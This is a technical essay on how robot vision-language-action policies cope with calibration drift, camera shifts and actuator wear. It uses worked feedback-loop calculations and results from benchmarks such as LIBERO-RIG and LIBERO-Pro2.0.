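Comparing hand and object in the image removes an offset. It leaves errors of direction, in which the hand sets off at a slight angle to the intended path. Suppose every motion comes out rotated by 10 degrees, and at each look the system commands half of the remaining distance. If r is the vector from hand to mug and R is the rotation, the next vector is r − ½·R·r, and its length is the old length times

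√(1 + ¼ − cos 10°) ≈ 0.515.

Without the rotation, each look would halve the remaining distance. With it, a hand that starts 300 mm from the mug is 155 mm away after one look, 80 mm after two and 41 mm after three. After ten looks it is 0.4 mm away, compared with 0.3 mm for an arm with no error. If the robot made the whole reach in a single open-loop move, it would miss by 2 × 300 × sin 5°, or about 52 mm.

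If the arm covers half the remaining gap at each look, the gap keeps shrinking until the rotation reaches about 75 degrees, which ordinary wear would not produce. An arm that travels 10 percent too far on every command also causes little trouble, because it covers 55 percent of the gap at each look instead of 50. In open loop, it would overshoot a 300 mm reach by 30 mm. The loop corrects for this latent fault without anyone having to identify it. This may be the proponents' best argument, since a pipeline's owner would have to find the fault before changing a parameter.

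Experiments with deliberately inaccurate arms also support this view. *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping* (2018) altered a real robot's motion so that a command along one axis also moved the hand along the others, at three levels of severity, with ten attempts per object. The closed-loop method outperformed the open-loop method at every level, and the open-loop method's success rate fell as low as 38 percent. *Learning a visuomotor controller for real world robotic grasping* (2017) found that repeated looks improved grasping even in a simulation without motion error, apparently by correcting mistakes that the system had made from a single depth image.

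Touch can also provide feedback. In simulation, *MAT* (2019) compared a robot hand with a learned controller that used touch to an open-loop vision system, under fixed camera calibration errors. With single familiar objects and an error of 2.5 cm, the hand with touch succeeded in 92.5 percent of grasps and the vision system in 55.8 percent. At 7.5 cm, the vision system's success rate fell to 18.8 percent.

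Visual feedback can't remove some errors, however many times the robot looks. Suppose the robot tries to move its hand half the remaining distance to a mug at each look, but the arm sags a little after each command and leaves the hand 2 mm too far away. A remaining distance of r mm then becomes ½r + 2, which stops shrinking at 4 mm. Chaumette and colleagues derive the same result for continuous motion, where a steady disturbance b leaves a lasting error of b/λ, with λ as the gain. A higher gain reduces the error, but too high a gain makes the robot unstable. In this example, moving the full distance at each look would still leave an error of 2 mm.

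The standard remedy is an integral term, which adds up past errors and feeds the sum back into the command. If the push is constant, the sum grows until it cancels the push and the error goes to zero. The controller can also estimate the push directly from the images and its own motion, and subtract it. A policy that computes each command from the current image alone can do neither. If the sag was there during training, the network may have learned to aim high. If the sag came later, the 4 mm error remains unless the policy has some memory of its recent motions. That error is harmless for a mug with more than a centimetre to spare on each side of the fingers, but it could ruin a tight insertion.

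### When the rigs differ in training

Variety in the training data changes which networks fit it. In the earlier toy example, data from many rigs can determine how much a network relies on the image alone and how much on the arm's reported position, which data from a single rig could not. A short calculation shows how strongly the varied data constrains this balance.

Suppose that the rigs' cameras point in slightly different directions, with a typical difference of 20 mm at the table. Relying on the reported position then produces errors of about 20 mm across the training set, and training penalises them. Say the image-only method has a typical error of 5 mm of its own, because the gripper is partly hidden or blurred. If the two errors are independent, the blend with the smallest average squared error gives the image-only method the weight

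λ = V / (V + N),

where V is 20² = 400 and N is 5² = 25. The weight is 0.94, and if a camera later turns by 2 degrees, the robot misses by about 1 mm. Had the rigs differed by only 2 mm, V would be 4, the weight would be 0.14 and the same turn would cause a miss of 18 mm. On this reckoning, a laboratory that mounts every camera with great care may train a more brittle policy than a careless one.

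However, with only 14 arms, the network could recognise each one from its bin and lighting and learn a separate conversion for each. It would then do well on all 14 arms but still fail when one of the cameras moved. Jiang and colleagues found that their policies took a similar shortcut, inferring the camera's pose from the static background. Training on more camera poses should make this shortcut less useful, and experiments that deliberately vary the camera can test whether it does.

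Varied training data also protects a policy only against the kinds of variation it contains. The 2016 robots always grasped from flat surfaces, and Levine and colleagues expected their system to do badly on shelves or in narrow cubbies. They claimed some robustness to small differences in gripper shape, but not to a substantially different robot. Varied data also may not be enough for the network to learn how to correct a latent fault. If some training arms overshoot and others fall short, and no single image shows which fault an arm has, the best command is a compromise between the two, and feedback has to correct the remaining error.

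### What developers build on it now

Newer policies mostly output commands directly instead of scoring sampled motions as the 2016 system did, but its lead author, Sergey Levine, still makes the argument from feedback. Levine, now a co-founder of the VLA developer Physical Intelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that robots probably don't need to be extremely precise "because we know that feedback can compensate for that". He said the research robot he used in 2014 cost $400,000, while each arm his company now uses costs about $3,000. He credits most of the fall to manufacturing and part of it to software that places lower demands on the hardware. Cheap arms presumably also drift faster, which would leave more error for feedback to correct. Levine was talking about precision, not durability, and he named reliability as one of the hardware problems that still concern him.

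Two of his colleagues, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, go further in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from one of the company's investors. According to its summary, they believe a lack of intelligence, rather than limited hardware, has held robotics back.

Physical Intelligence's main evidence for the value of varied data is a model it released in April 2026. *π0.7* (2026) calls broad and diverse data, including data from many different robots, the key to generalisation. The model folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all the shirt-folding data came from a much smaller robot. Its success rate matched that of human operators who had an average of 375 hours of experience and were also trying the task on those arms for the first time.

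Going from a small robot to a large one is a far bigger change than a sagging camera mount, but it is weaker evidence of tolerance than it looks, because the industrial arms were in the training data. They were doing other tasks, so the network had already been fitted to their geometry and response. The experiment shows that a skill can move between two rigs that the training data cover, whereas drift produces a rig that they don't. Physical Intelligence also reports that simply merging the different sources gave poor results. The developers had to label the data, and they put a fact about the rig back in as an explicit input, with a label for whether the commands are for the joints or for the hand.

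When Physical Intelligence released an earlier model in February 2025, it warned that versions tuned for ALOHA, a two-armed research platform, "might be quite sensitive to overall robot setup", though they did run on a station that was absent from the training data. In October 2026, it began offering its latest models through an online service where customers can upload data and fine-tune a model for their own robots, which suggests that the individual robot's setup still matters.

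### Where looking again stops helping

Policies that issue action chunks use new camera images less often than the 2016 system did, and their error depends on how far the hand moves after the last image. If motion is rotated by 10 degrees, the hand misses by about 17 mm for every 100 mm it moves without a new image. A hand moving at 100 mm per second covers 100 mm in a one-second chunk, the length used by the VLA in the TiPToP comparison. With two to five images per second, it would move 20 to 50 mm between images and miss by 3 to 9 mm. With a 2-degree error, which is more typical of slow drift, the miss over a one-second chunk is only 3.5 mm. Long chunks therefore weaken the argument from feedback but do not refute it.

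Cameras can also leave part of a motion without visual feedback. In *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping*, the depth camera could not be used to update the grasp once the gripper was within 70 mm of the object, and the paper attributes the closed-loop method's remaining losses to this. Over that distance, a 10-degree error in the direction of travel would put the gripper about 12 mm off target.

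The system must also locate the hand correctly. In *Optimization of sim-to-real transfer in the humanoid robot NICO* (2026), a low-cost humanoid grasped objects with 72.7 percent success using visual feedback, and with 96.7 percent using a carefully fitted calibration within the area it covered. The two figures cover different areas, which may explain part of the gap. But in several positions the feedback method badly misjudged where the hand was, because the background behind it was too far away. A fresh calibration can outperform mediocre feedback, but the experiment didn't run long enough for the calibration to go stale.

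With a wrist camera, the errors may not cancel at all. Chaumette and colleagues describe a way to avoid calibration in which an engineer puts the robot in the right pose once and records the view, which the controller then reproduces. If the camera later turns by 2 degrees in its mount, the controller can still reproduce the recorded view perfectly, but the gripper has moved relative to the camera. If the grasp point is 150 mm from the lens, the gripper closes about 5 mm off. The system can detect this error only if the fingertips are in the image and it uses them.

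A policy that has memorised which arm pose goes with which place in the image does not benefit from cancellation. After the 2-degree turn in the mug example, every new image leads it to the same wrong pose, 21 mm from the mug, so further images only make the hand reach that pose more precisely.

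## How much success is lost when the robot's setup changes

Researchers can't tell from demonstrations how well a policy will work on a changed rig, so they have to change the rig and count the failures. In October 2026, Cui and colleagues published such results for nine VLAs on their benchmark LIBERO-RIG.

The study used the instructions, objects and starting positions from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for a single arm, and changed one thing about the robot's setup at a time. Six of the eleven changes are observable: the angle, position and lens of the fixed camera, the mount of the wrist camera, the position of the robot's base and the height of the table. Four are latent: commands that come out rotated, commands that come out too strong or too weak, a control loop that runs at the wrong rate, and noise in the hand position that the robot reports. The last is a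 change in the size of the gripper pads. Each change has five levels of severity. The study ran 500 attempts for each combination of task suite, change and level, for a total of 881,500 simulated attempts.

### Small changes and sudden drops

Eight of the nine policies could attempt all four task suites. Their pooled success rate was 0.932 on the unaltered rig. It fell to 0.914 at the mildest level of change, then to 0.845, 0.767, 0.591 and 0.509 at the next four levels.

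The changes at the mildest level are roughly what a careful technician might overlook: a 2-degree twist of the fixed camera, a 1 cm shift of the base with a 2-degree turn, or commands that are all 5 percent too strong or too weak. This was the only level at which Cui and colleagues could rule out a loss of more than 5 percent of nominal success. At the next level, with a 5-degree camera twist or a 2 cm base shift, the policies lost 9 percent of nominal success.

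The averages hide large differences between policies. In the earlier pipeline example, a 2-degree turn of the camera misplaced the mug by 21 mm. In the simulator, six of the eight policies lost less than one percentage point after a 2-degree twist, while X-VLA lost about 12 points and NORA about 20. NORA uses only the fixed camera, so it has no second view, and X-VLA issues absolute poses, which turn out to matter a good deal. The other six results are decent evidence that learned policies can tolerate a small camera error that would directly shift a pipeline's coordinates. They don't show that a pipeline would have failed these tasks, because nobody tested one.

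Small shifts of the robot's base lowered success more. When the base moved by 2 cm and turned by 5 degrees, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a common open VLA, fell from 0.966 to 0.804. With the same shift, the success rate of π0.5, the strongest policy in the study, fell only from 0.969 to 0.943.

Some of the declines were abrupt. π0.5 succeeded in 91 percent of attempts with its wrist camera twisted by 4 degrees and displaced by 10 mm, but in 37 percent at 8 degrees and 20 mm. The earlier gripper-clearance calculation predicts this kind of drop. An operator who watched only the success rate would get little warning of it.

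At the middle severity, every policy scored 5 to 18 points lower on LIBERO-10, the suite of long tasks, than on the other three suites. In most cases, the policies already scored lower on LIBERO-10 before the setup changed, so the change does not account for the whole gap.

### Which changes did the most damage

At the middle severity, moving the fixed camera to a new position reduced pooled success the most, to 0.448. Success was 0.596 when the camera was twisted in place and 0.692 when the robot's base was moved. It was 0.752 with rotated commands, 0.777 with a different lens and 0.786 with the wrong control rate. Success was 0.846 with either a changed table height or a changed pad size, 0.890 with a displaced wrist camera and 0.908 with commands of the wrong strength. Noise in the reported hand position had no visible effect, with success at 0.931.

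The table gives pooled success for four of these changes, with the size of each change in brackets. Its last column shows how much change the policies could take before losing more than a tenth of their nominal success, from the most fragile policy to the most tolerant.

| Change to the rig | Middle severity | Highest severity | Change tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera moved around the workspace | 0.448 (20°) | 0.306 (50°) | less than 5° to 10° |
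| Commands rotated about the vertical | 0.752 (10°) | 0.279 (25°) | 2° to at least 25° |
| Commands too strong or too weak | 0.908 (20%) | 0.74 (50%) | 20% to at least 50% |
| Gripper pads larger or smaller | 0.846 (15%) | 0.73 (25%) | 10% to 15% |

The ranking depends on how large Cui and colleagues made each change. Their middle level moves the camera 20 degrees around the workspace and changes its distance by a fifth, which is closer to a new installation than to a sagging mount. There is no basis for equating that with a 15 percent change in a rubber pad. The tolerances are more useful because an engineer can compare them with how much a particular robot drifts in a year.

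### What the arm reports and what it does

Noise in the reported hand position did little harm to most policies, but this does not show that they would tolerate faulty joint sensors. Cui and colleagues corrupted only the report sent to the policy, while the controller that moves the arm still had the true values. Two of the policies, NORA and MolmoAct, never use the report, and most of the others apparently located the arm by sight. OpenVLA-OFT kept its nominal success of 0.970 on one suite even with the report fully corrupted. X-VLA was the exception, falling from 0.976 to 0.777 at the harshest level.

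At a typical error of 2 cm, the same noise did more harm when it went into the controller's own estimate of the arm's position. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96 percent of attempts when only the reported position was noisy, but in 47 percent when the controller's estimate was. At 5 mm, the noise did no visible harm in either case.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a joint whose zero has slipped corrupts both the reported joint position and the controller. Their standard test therefore understates this fault. The test noise also varied randomly from step to step, whereas a slipped zero pushes the arm the same way every time, so averaging can't remove the error.

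### Absolute goals and relative moves

X-VLA was the only policy in the study with absolute actions. With rotated commands, its success rate averaged 0.968 over the five severities, compared with 0.976 under nominal conditions. The other seven policies averaged between 0.460 and 0.781 with rotated commands.

The difference probably depends on whether errors can be corrected between observations. In one logged example, a chunk of eight delta commands moved OpenVLA-OFT's hand by 4.8 cm. If all eight were rotated by 10 degrees, the hand would end about 8 mm to one side before the policy's next observation. Cui and colleagues hypothesize that with an absolute goal, the controller can correct the error along the way. The comparison can't confirm this, since X-VLA also differs from the others in its training data and chunk length.

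The same policy did badly when the view changed. It averaged 0.295 when the fixed camera moved, 0.329 when the camera twisted, and 0.555 when the table height changed, the lowest of the eight on that last test. A network that outputs absolute poses has to convert what it sees into a position in space. It can't steer by the gap between hand and object, as a delta policy can, so the error from a changed view doesn't cancel out.

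X-VLA's score of 0.859 when the robot's base moved, the best of the eight, does not seem to fit the other results. A likely reason, according to Li and colleagues, is that LIBERO expresses positions in a frame fixed to the room, so a robot that has moved still receives the right target, whereas a real arm measures positions from its own base. When Li and colleagues switched to the robot's frame, the drop in π0.5's success under a large base shift (up to 10 cm and 15 degrees) grew from 10.5 to 22.0 points. Cui and colleagues describe no such correction, so their base-shift scores are probably too high, especially X-VLA's.

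X-VLA's score of 0.968 under rotated commands needs a similar qualification, because Cui and colleagues rotated the displacement between the hand and its goal but left the goal where the policy had put it. If a calibration error rotated the goal itself by 10 degrees about the base, a goal 0.6 m away would land about 105 mm from the right place, and the controller would move the hand to that wrong position. The score therefore shows that X-VLA tolerates distorted motion, but not that it tolerates stale extrinsics in general.

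Joint offsets reverse the advantage, favoring policies that command changes in angle over those that command absolute angles. If a policy commands an absolute angle a and the joint's zero is off by δ, the joint settles at a + δ on every attempt. If the policy commands a change in angle instead, the encoder is off by the same δ before and after the move, so the change is correct.

Experiments on policies with absolute joint targets found very large losses in success. *RoboAda* (2026) added constant offsets, such as 1.7 and 2.9 degrees, to the joint targets of a simulated two-armed robot, and the policy's success rate averaged 13.8 percent. A 1.7-degree error at one shoulder joint shifts a hand that is half a metre from the joint by about 15 mm, and the other joints in this experiment were off as well.

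*Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the same on real robots. The tasks were putting a corn cob on a plate, inserting a tube, capping a marker and assembling a ring. The unaltered policy succeeded in 88.8 percent of runs, but in only 7.5 percent with a constant bias in where the joints went and 5.0 percent with mis-zeroed encoders. A run counted as a success if any of up to six attempts worked, so the policy was repeating the same miss. The paper doesn't give the size of the offsets, so the loss per degree can't be calculated.

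These experiments didn't include a matching policy with delta actions, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Still, absolute goals seem to protect against motion that is rotated or scaled, while delta actions should protect against a shifted zero. Wear can cause either problem, so an engineer choosing an action format for robustness has to guess which will occur first.

### Overshoot when the control loop slows down

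The worst result at the fourth severity level came from a slow control loop. The policies had learned at 20 commands per second, and when the rate dropped to 5, pooled success fell to 0.153.

Cui and colleagues traced this to overshoot. At 20 commands per second, the simulated arm covers only about 17 percent of each commanded displacement, so policies learn to compensate by commanding nearly the maximum, 5 cm. At 5 commands per second, the arm has four times as long to act on each command and covers about 64 percent. The policy can't detect the change and keeps commanding displacements that are now too large. When Cui and colleagues replayed at the slower rate a chunk of eight commands that had moved the hand 4.8 cm, the hand travelled 17.4 cm.

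They also tested how much of the lost success came from the longer time between observations. At the slow rate, giving OpenVLA-OFT four times as much simulated time raised its success only from 10 to 21 percent of nominal. Giving it a new observation every 0.4 seconds, as at the normal rate, raised its success to 80 percent. π0.5 improved a lot with either change, and somewhat more with frequent observations.

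Ordinary wear won't slow a control loop to a quarter of its speed, and a change from 20 to 25 commands per second reduced success by almost nothing. But the mechanism is the same as in the earlier toy example, where the network's weights encoded the arm's response. A worn actuator changes that response by a few percent, which is closer to the test with commands of the wrong strength, where even a 20 percent error reduced success by only about 2 points. Of the faults that no camera can show, wrong command strength best supports the argument from feedback.

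### Worn pads and oversized pads

Half of the tests behind the pad figures enlarged the pads, and the other half shrank them. To separate the two effects, Cui and colleagues replayed recorded human demonstrations with the altered pads. With smaller pads, the replays succeeded at 89 to 100 percent of their usual rate at every level of shrinkage. With the largest pads, that figure fell to between 37 and 72 percent, depending on the suite.

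In one task, the robot must put a mug in a microwave and close the door. With the largest pads, no policy succeeded more than twice in 22 attempts, because the gripper picked up the mug and then dropped it on the way. The larger pads did not block the grasp, since even the largest took only 2 mm from the gripper's opening.

Wear makes pads smaller, so only the undersized case, which did no harm, resembles drift. But the test replayed demonstrations, which can't adapt their grip, and the policies may have performed differently. The simulation also changed only the pads' shape. Real rubber gets smoother or harder as it wears, and the loss of friction may matter more than the loss of a millimetre of thickness. The oversized case is still relevant to maintenance, because if an operator records demonstrations on worn pads and later fits new ones, the new pads will be thicker than any in the policy's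 training demonstrations.

### Seventeen policies on a second benchmark

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) covers 17 policies and a much wider set of disturbances, including 22 changes that are in place before the robot starts and 20 that occur during the task. The fixed changes lowered average success by 25 to 42 points, depending on the policy. The changes during the task lowered it by 17 to 33 points, with an average of 26.5.

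Most of these changes, such as swapped objects, reworded instructions and obstacles in the path, have nothing to do with drift. The lowest scores come from a fixed change labelled S20, on which 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in 5 percent of attempts or fewer. According to the benchmark's appendix, S20 is a timing fault: a constant delay, a changed rate of control or replanning, or a different number of commands executed per observation. The near-zero scores therefore reflect sensitivity to software settings and are very little evidence about wear. The other two policies, X-VLA at 71.7 percent and LingBot-VA at 86.7 percent, both collapsed at the slow control rate in LIBERO-RIG, so a policy that tolerates one timing fault can still fail under another.

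Two of the fixed changes do resemble drift. One offsets the cameras, and the other, S18, applies a constant calibration error to the robot's base, its tool position, a joint's zero or the centre of its grasp. On S18, π0.5 averaged about 91 percent success, close to its nominal 93. OpenVLA-OFT averaged 90 against a nominal 97, and X-VLA averaged 36 against 95. That agrees with the reasoning about shifted zeros, although the benchmark mixes four kinds of offset and its catalogue doesn't give their sizes.

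A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera averaged 41 percent on the calibration errors, less than half the score of the version with one. On the camera offsets, it scored 65 percent while the version with a wrist camera scored 15, possibly because the offsets could apply to either camera, depending on the task. A wrist camera seems to help a policy correct for a displaced arm, but it also adds another mount that can slip. In LIBERO-RIG, the worst wrist-camera displacement reduced π0.5 to 19 percent, while NORA, which does not use that camera, was unaffected.

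π0.5 failed every attempt with the camera offsets in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, yet averaged 87 percent across camera twists of 2 to 25 degrees in LIBERO-RIG. Without angles from both studies, nobody can reconcile the two figures, and a bare statement that a VLA "fails when the camera moves" means little.

The timing of a camera shift also matters. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), another simulated benchmark, X-VLA succeeded in 68.2 percent of 1,000 cases with the original camera view. With a quarter of the full camera shift, it succeeded in 51.7 percent when the shift came partway through the task and 36.0 percent when it was present from the start. The other two policies tested also did better when the shift came partway through. The lower figure is the relevant one for drift because a drifted robot begins every task with the shifted view.

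### Losses per degree and per millimetre on real robots

Physical experiments with a known error are rarer, and several of them used systems other than VLAs. *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2023) drew on about 1,500 real trajectories. The method estimates how far an object has moved since a single demonstration and shifts the demonstrated motion to match. With a camera 80 cm from the workspace, a calibration error of about 4 degrees or 7 cm corresponded to an average success rate of about 50 percent. An error of only 2 degrees or 2 cm in estimating the object's position corresponded to the same success rate. The method probably tolerates bad calibration because it uses the calibration only to convert the object's movement from camera to robot coordinates. If the object hasn't moved since the demonstration, a wrong calibration has no effect.

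Fitting LEGO bricks tolerates far less error. In *Eye-in-Finger* (2025), a robot picked and placed bricks with deliberate calibration errors, 12 times for each size of error. In open loop, without feedback to correct its motion, its success rate dropped sharply beyond 0.8 mm. With cameras in the fingers to correct the motion, it stayed at 100 percent up to 2.0 mm. A fixed camera 0.6 m away would introduce a 0.8 mm error if it turned by less than a tenth of a degree. Grasping loose objects tolerates much larger errors. In the real-robot tests in *MAT*, a vision-only system succeeded 20 to 26 percent of the time with a 5 cm offset, while the learned controller with touch stayed above 90 percent.

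For VLAs, Li and colleagues come closest to measuring how much success is lost to a shift of known size on a real robot. They moved the table and camera together by 10 cm relative to the arm, which is equivalent to shifting the robot's base, and in other trials moved the camera's tripod. Their correction method raised success under these shifts by 36.7 percentage points. They report that this closed 87 percent of the gap to a policy given the true shifts, so the whole gap was about 42 points. However, a 10 cm shift is the size of error that careless docking would cause, and several times the drift a stationary robot should accumulate.

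The task can matter as much as the size of the shift. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained a policy on several real camera positions and tested it from new ones. The policy closed a laptop lid in 30 of 30 attempts but hung headphones on a stand in only 14 of 30. A figure for loss per degree therefore applies only to the policy and task it was measured on. The tolerable error ranges from 0.8 mm for LEGO bricks to 7 cm for the one-shot method, a factor of almost 90.

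The most realistic result may be one in which nobody injected an error. Zhang and colleagues trained the ring-assembly policy on one workstation, then ran it on two others with the same kind of robot, skipping calibration. Success fell from 95 percent to 70 percent on one and 10 percent on the other. The differences between workstations came from manufacture and assembly rather than age, but they are real and affect many joints at once.

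### Whether a fixed offset can stand in for drift

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers imposed a constant error and then measured success. This is a reasonable test of gradual drift for most of the policies here, because they have frozen weights and little or no memory. A camera that sags over a year hardly moves during a 15-second task, so the policy effectively faces a fixed offset on each attempt. A system that keeps learning, or that remembers earlier attempts, could behave differently.

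The sizes of the faults are a bigger problem. Cui and colleagues say they don't claim that their mild levels represent measured drift. The few published measurements are mostly smaller than the faults in these tests. For example, the fine-grained joint correction on the RAVEN-II surgical robot was still accurate to about half a degree after six idle hours, compared with the 1.7 degrees in *RoboAda*. A policy that tolerates 10 degrees of camera rotation would last 20 years, longer than the robot itself, if the mount turned by half a degree a year, but only about five months if it turned by half a degree a week. Nobody has published the drift rates needed to tell which case is typical.

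The direction of a fault also affects how much success is lost. LIBERO-RIG picks a new direction for most faults on each attempt and averages the results. A real mount sags one way and stays there, so a robot may do consistently better or worse than that average. The pad results show how much the effect can vary with direction.

A constant offset also can't represent some forms of wear. A loose gear causes an error that depends on which way the joint last turned, and a worn arm sags more under a heavy load than a light one. A policy or pipeline that copes with a fixed 2-degree error may not cope with one that changes sign in the middle of a reach.

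Real robots also accumulate several faults at once. Li and colleagues tested π0.5 in simulation and found that a large camera shift lowered success by 13.5 points, a large base shift by 22.0, and both together by 35.5, exactly the sum. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* found a larger combined effect. Five policies each succeeded in at least 70 percent of attempts with either a tighter opening or a recoloured object, but in only 9 to 13 percent with both. Those changes affect the task rather than the robot's setup, but they are reason enough not to assume that losses simply add up.

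The two October benchmarks also include no modular pipeline, so they can't show whether one with a stale calibration would have lost more success on the same tasks. They do show that learned policies differ greatly in how much change they tolerate, and that the best lose little success when the setup shifts by a few degrees or a centimetre or two.

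## Whether varied training data protects against drift

A policy may tolerate a changed rig because of its training data, its cameras or its action format, and most of the VLAs in LIBERO-RIG differ in all three. Comparing OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus comes close to a controlled test. They have the same network design, inputs and action format, and their success rates on the unaltered rig are almost equal, at 0.966 and 0.970. The main difference is that OFT-Plus had extra training on deliberately altered scenes.

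### The same network with and without altered scenes

For *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the extra training data by replaying the recorded actions from LIBERO demonstrations in altered simulations. They changed the fixed camera's view, lighting, textures, image quality or instruction wording, or added objects, and kept only the runs that still succeeded. They then trained OpenVLA-OFT for another 100,000 steps on the resulting set of more than 20,000 demonstrations.

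Cui and colleagues then tested both versions. The table gives success rates averaged over the five severity levels.

| Change to the rig | In the extra training? | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera twisted | yes | 0.701 | 0.867 |
| Fixed camera moved | yes | 0.590 | 0.787 |
| Fixed camera's lens changed | yes | 0.874 | 0.922 |
| Wrist camera displaced | no | 0.730 | 0.723 |
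| Robot base shifted | no | 0.589 | 0.608 |
| Table height changed | no | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Commands rotated | no | 0.673 | 0.663 |
| Commands too strong or weak | no | 0.910 | 0.911 |
| Control loop at wrong rate | no | 0.661 | 0.653 |
| Gripper pads resized | no | 0.872 | 0.874 |

The extra training helped a lot with the fixed camera. At the largest twist, 25 degrees, OFT-Plus succeeded in 66 percent of attempts, compared with 31 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. Fei and colleagues list twists of only 2 to 10 degrees for their own benchmark, so the tolerance apparently extends beyond the range in training. When the commands were rotated by 25 degrees instead, both versions succeeded in about one attempt in seven.

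Cui and colleagues conclude that visual robustness training doesn't help with faults the camera can't see. In their results, OFT-Plus also gained almost nothing on three visible faults: a displaced wrist camera, a shifted base and a changed table height. The wrist camera is the most telling case, because OFT-Plus had learned to cope with a different camera being moved and this didn't carry over.

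The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since OFT-Plus had more training as well as more varied training. But more training alone would presumably have raised the other scores too. There is also some evidence that the extra training helped slightly with conditions it didn't cover. On the benchmark that Fei and colleagues built, it raised success with a changed camera from 55.6 to 92.8 percent. Success from unfamiliar starting positions of the arm, which weren't in the extra data, rose from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. That is a real gain, but the policy still failed in about seven attempts out of ten.

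### Camera gains that cost something elsewhere

Before settling the design of LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues tried to train a more tolerant policy. They replayed LIBERO demonstrations under randomly placed cameras, mixed these with the original data and fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on the mixture. They scored each policy by dividing its success rate on each altered rig by its success rate on the unaltered one, then averaging over eight kinds of change. The original policy scored 0.79 and the retrained one 0.76.

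The retrained policy coped better with moved cameras, scoring 0.95 or more on the two suites of short tasks that had supplied the replayed demonstrations. Its scores for latent faults didn't change, and success on the long tasks fell to 0.69 even without any changes to the setup. A second mixture with more long tasks raised that figure to 0.85 but lost most of the camera gains, and its overall score was only about 0.71.

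Cui and colleagues attribute the loss to a training mixture with too few long demonstrations. OFT-Plus supports that explanation and shows that the loss is avoidable, because it kept a success rate of 0.950 on the long tasks after its own extra training. Still, a developer who retrains a policy to tolerate one kind of drift has to test it again on everything else.

### Training two views to produce one action

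Varied data includes many camera views, but ordinary training never compares a network's outputs for two views of the same scene. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* adds that comparison to the training of π0.5.

Like several recent VLAs, π0.5 produces actions by flow matching. It starts from random noise and turns it into an action chunk in small steps, and the network predicts the direction of each step. The network is trained on blends of a demonstrated action chunk a and random noise ε to predict the difference between them, u = ε − a.

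The new method takes one moment from a demonstration and renders it twice, from the usual camera and from a moved one. The right action is the same in both pictures. If the network's two predictions are v₀ and v₁, the ordinary loss is the average of their squared errors:

½ (‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖v₁ − u‖²)

The method adds a penalty for disagreement, w·‖v₁ − v₀‖². A little algebra shows what this does. Write v̄ for the mean of the two predictions and δ for half the difference between them. The total loss then equals

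‖v̄ − u‖² + (1 + 4w)·‖δ‖²

The first term depends only on whether the predictions are right on average, and the second only on how far they differ between views. Ordinary training already penalises this difference with a weight of 1. In the experiments, setting w to 0.10 raised that weight to about 2.8, because the two losses average over different numbers of dimensions. The extra term therefore adds no information about the right action and only increases the penalty for predictions that depend on the camera.

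The study hid the wrist camera's images during both training and testing. This makes the result easier to interpret, because an unchanged second camera can account for much of a policy's apparent tolerance of camera changes. On the benchmark by Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 56.4 percent of attempts when the fixed camera was changed, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded in 10.4 percent. The table gives π0.5's success rates without its wrist camera under the same benchmark's camera changes.

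| Training | Usual camera | Changed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Usual camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Public camera-varied data from LIBERO-Plus | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Paired views, ordinary loss | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Paired views with the disagreement penalty | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Penalty applied to mismatched pairs | 50.8% | 25.8% |

The paired data accounted for 63 of the 70 points gained over training with the usual camera only, and the penalty accounted for about 7. This strongly supports the defenders of learned policies on camera pose, because with enough views the same network goes from failing most attempts to completing most of them, and it performs no worse with the camera in its usual place. The mismatched pairs confirm that the penalty works only when both pictures show the same moment.

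### Cameras that the training left out

A drifting camera may end up somewhere that no training view covered. To test this, the study retrained the policies without certain ranges of camera pose, then tested them in those ranges. Beyond the edge of the training range, the penalty improved results when the camera moved sideways around the table, changed its distance or turned, but worsened them when the camera was higher up. The training pairs included elevations of 0 and 8 degrees, and at 15 degrees the policy with the penalty did worse than the one without it in both training runs. Vertical movement matters for drift because gravity pulls a loose mount downwards, although a sag of a degree or two would stay much closer to the trained views than the 15 degrees tested here.

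The real-robot version used three cameras that filmed each demonstration at the same time. From those three positions, the policy trained with the ordinary loss succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts and the policy with the penalty in 79. From three new positions, the ordinary policy's successes fell by two fifths, to 48, while the policy with the penalty succeeded in 67. With so few views, a network can apparently learn each one separately, which was also a possible explanation for the success of Google's 14 grasping arms. The new positions were farther away, partway around the table or higher up, so a slight sag in the camera's position should reduce success less.

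The method also needs images of the same moment from several cameras. *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that most demonstration datasets have only one view of the scene plus a camera on the hand, and proposes using more views of each demonstration. Each human demonstration then yields several training examples, which adds variety without requiring more demonstrations.

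### What DROID varies and what it holds fixed

Large real-world datasets could supply variety that no single laboratory would create on purpose. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most deliberate attempts to collect such data. Over 12 months, 50 people at 13 institutions recorded 76,000 successful demonstrations, about 350 hours, in 564 scenes. They typically moved the robot to a new scene after about 20 minutes of recording. During a session, the software periodically prompted them to nudge the robot's base, change the lighting, or move and recalibrate the external cameras.

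The resulting dataset covers 1,417 camera viewpoints and includes the measured extrinsics for each. This is the right kind of variety for a camera that drifts or a base that docks slightly out of position.

All 18 robots used the same models of arm and gripper and the same controller, running at 15 commands a second. Khazatsky and colleagues standardised the hardware to get consistent control across so many sites. That is sensible for collecting data, but it removes much of the variety in how arms respond to commands. The arms presumably aged a little over the year and differed slightly in their joint zeros. The paper doesn't report measuring this, so it doesn't show how much wear the data reflect.

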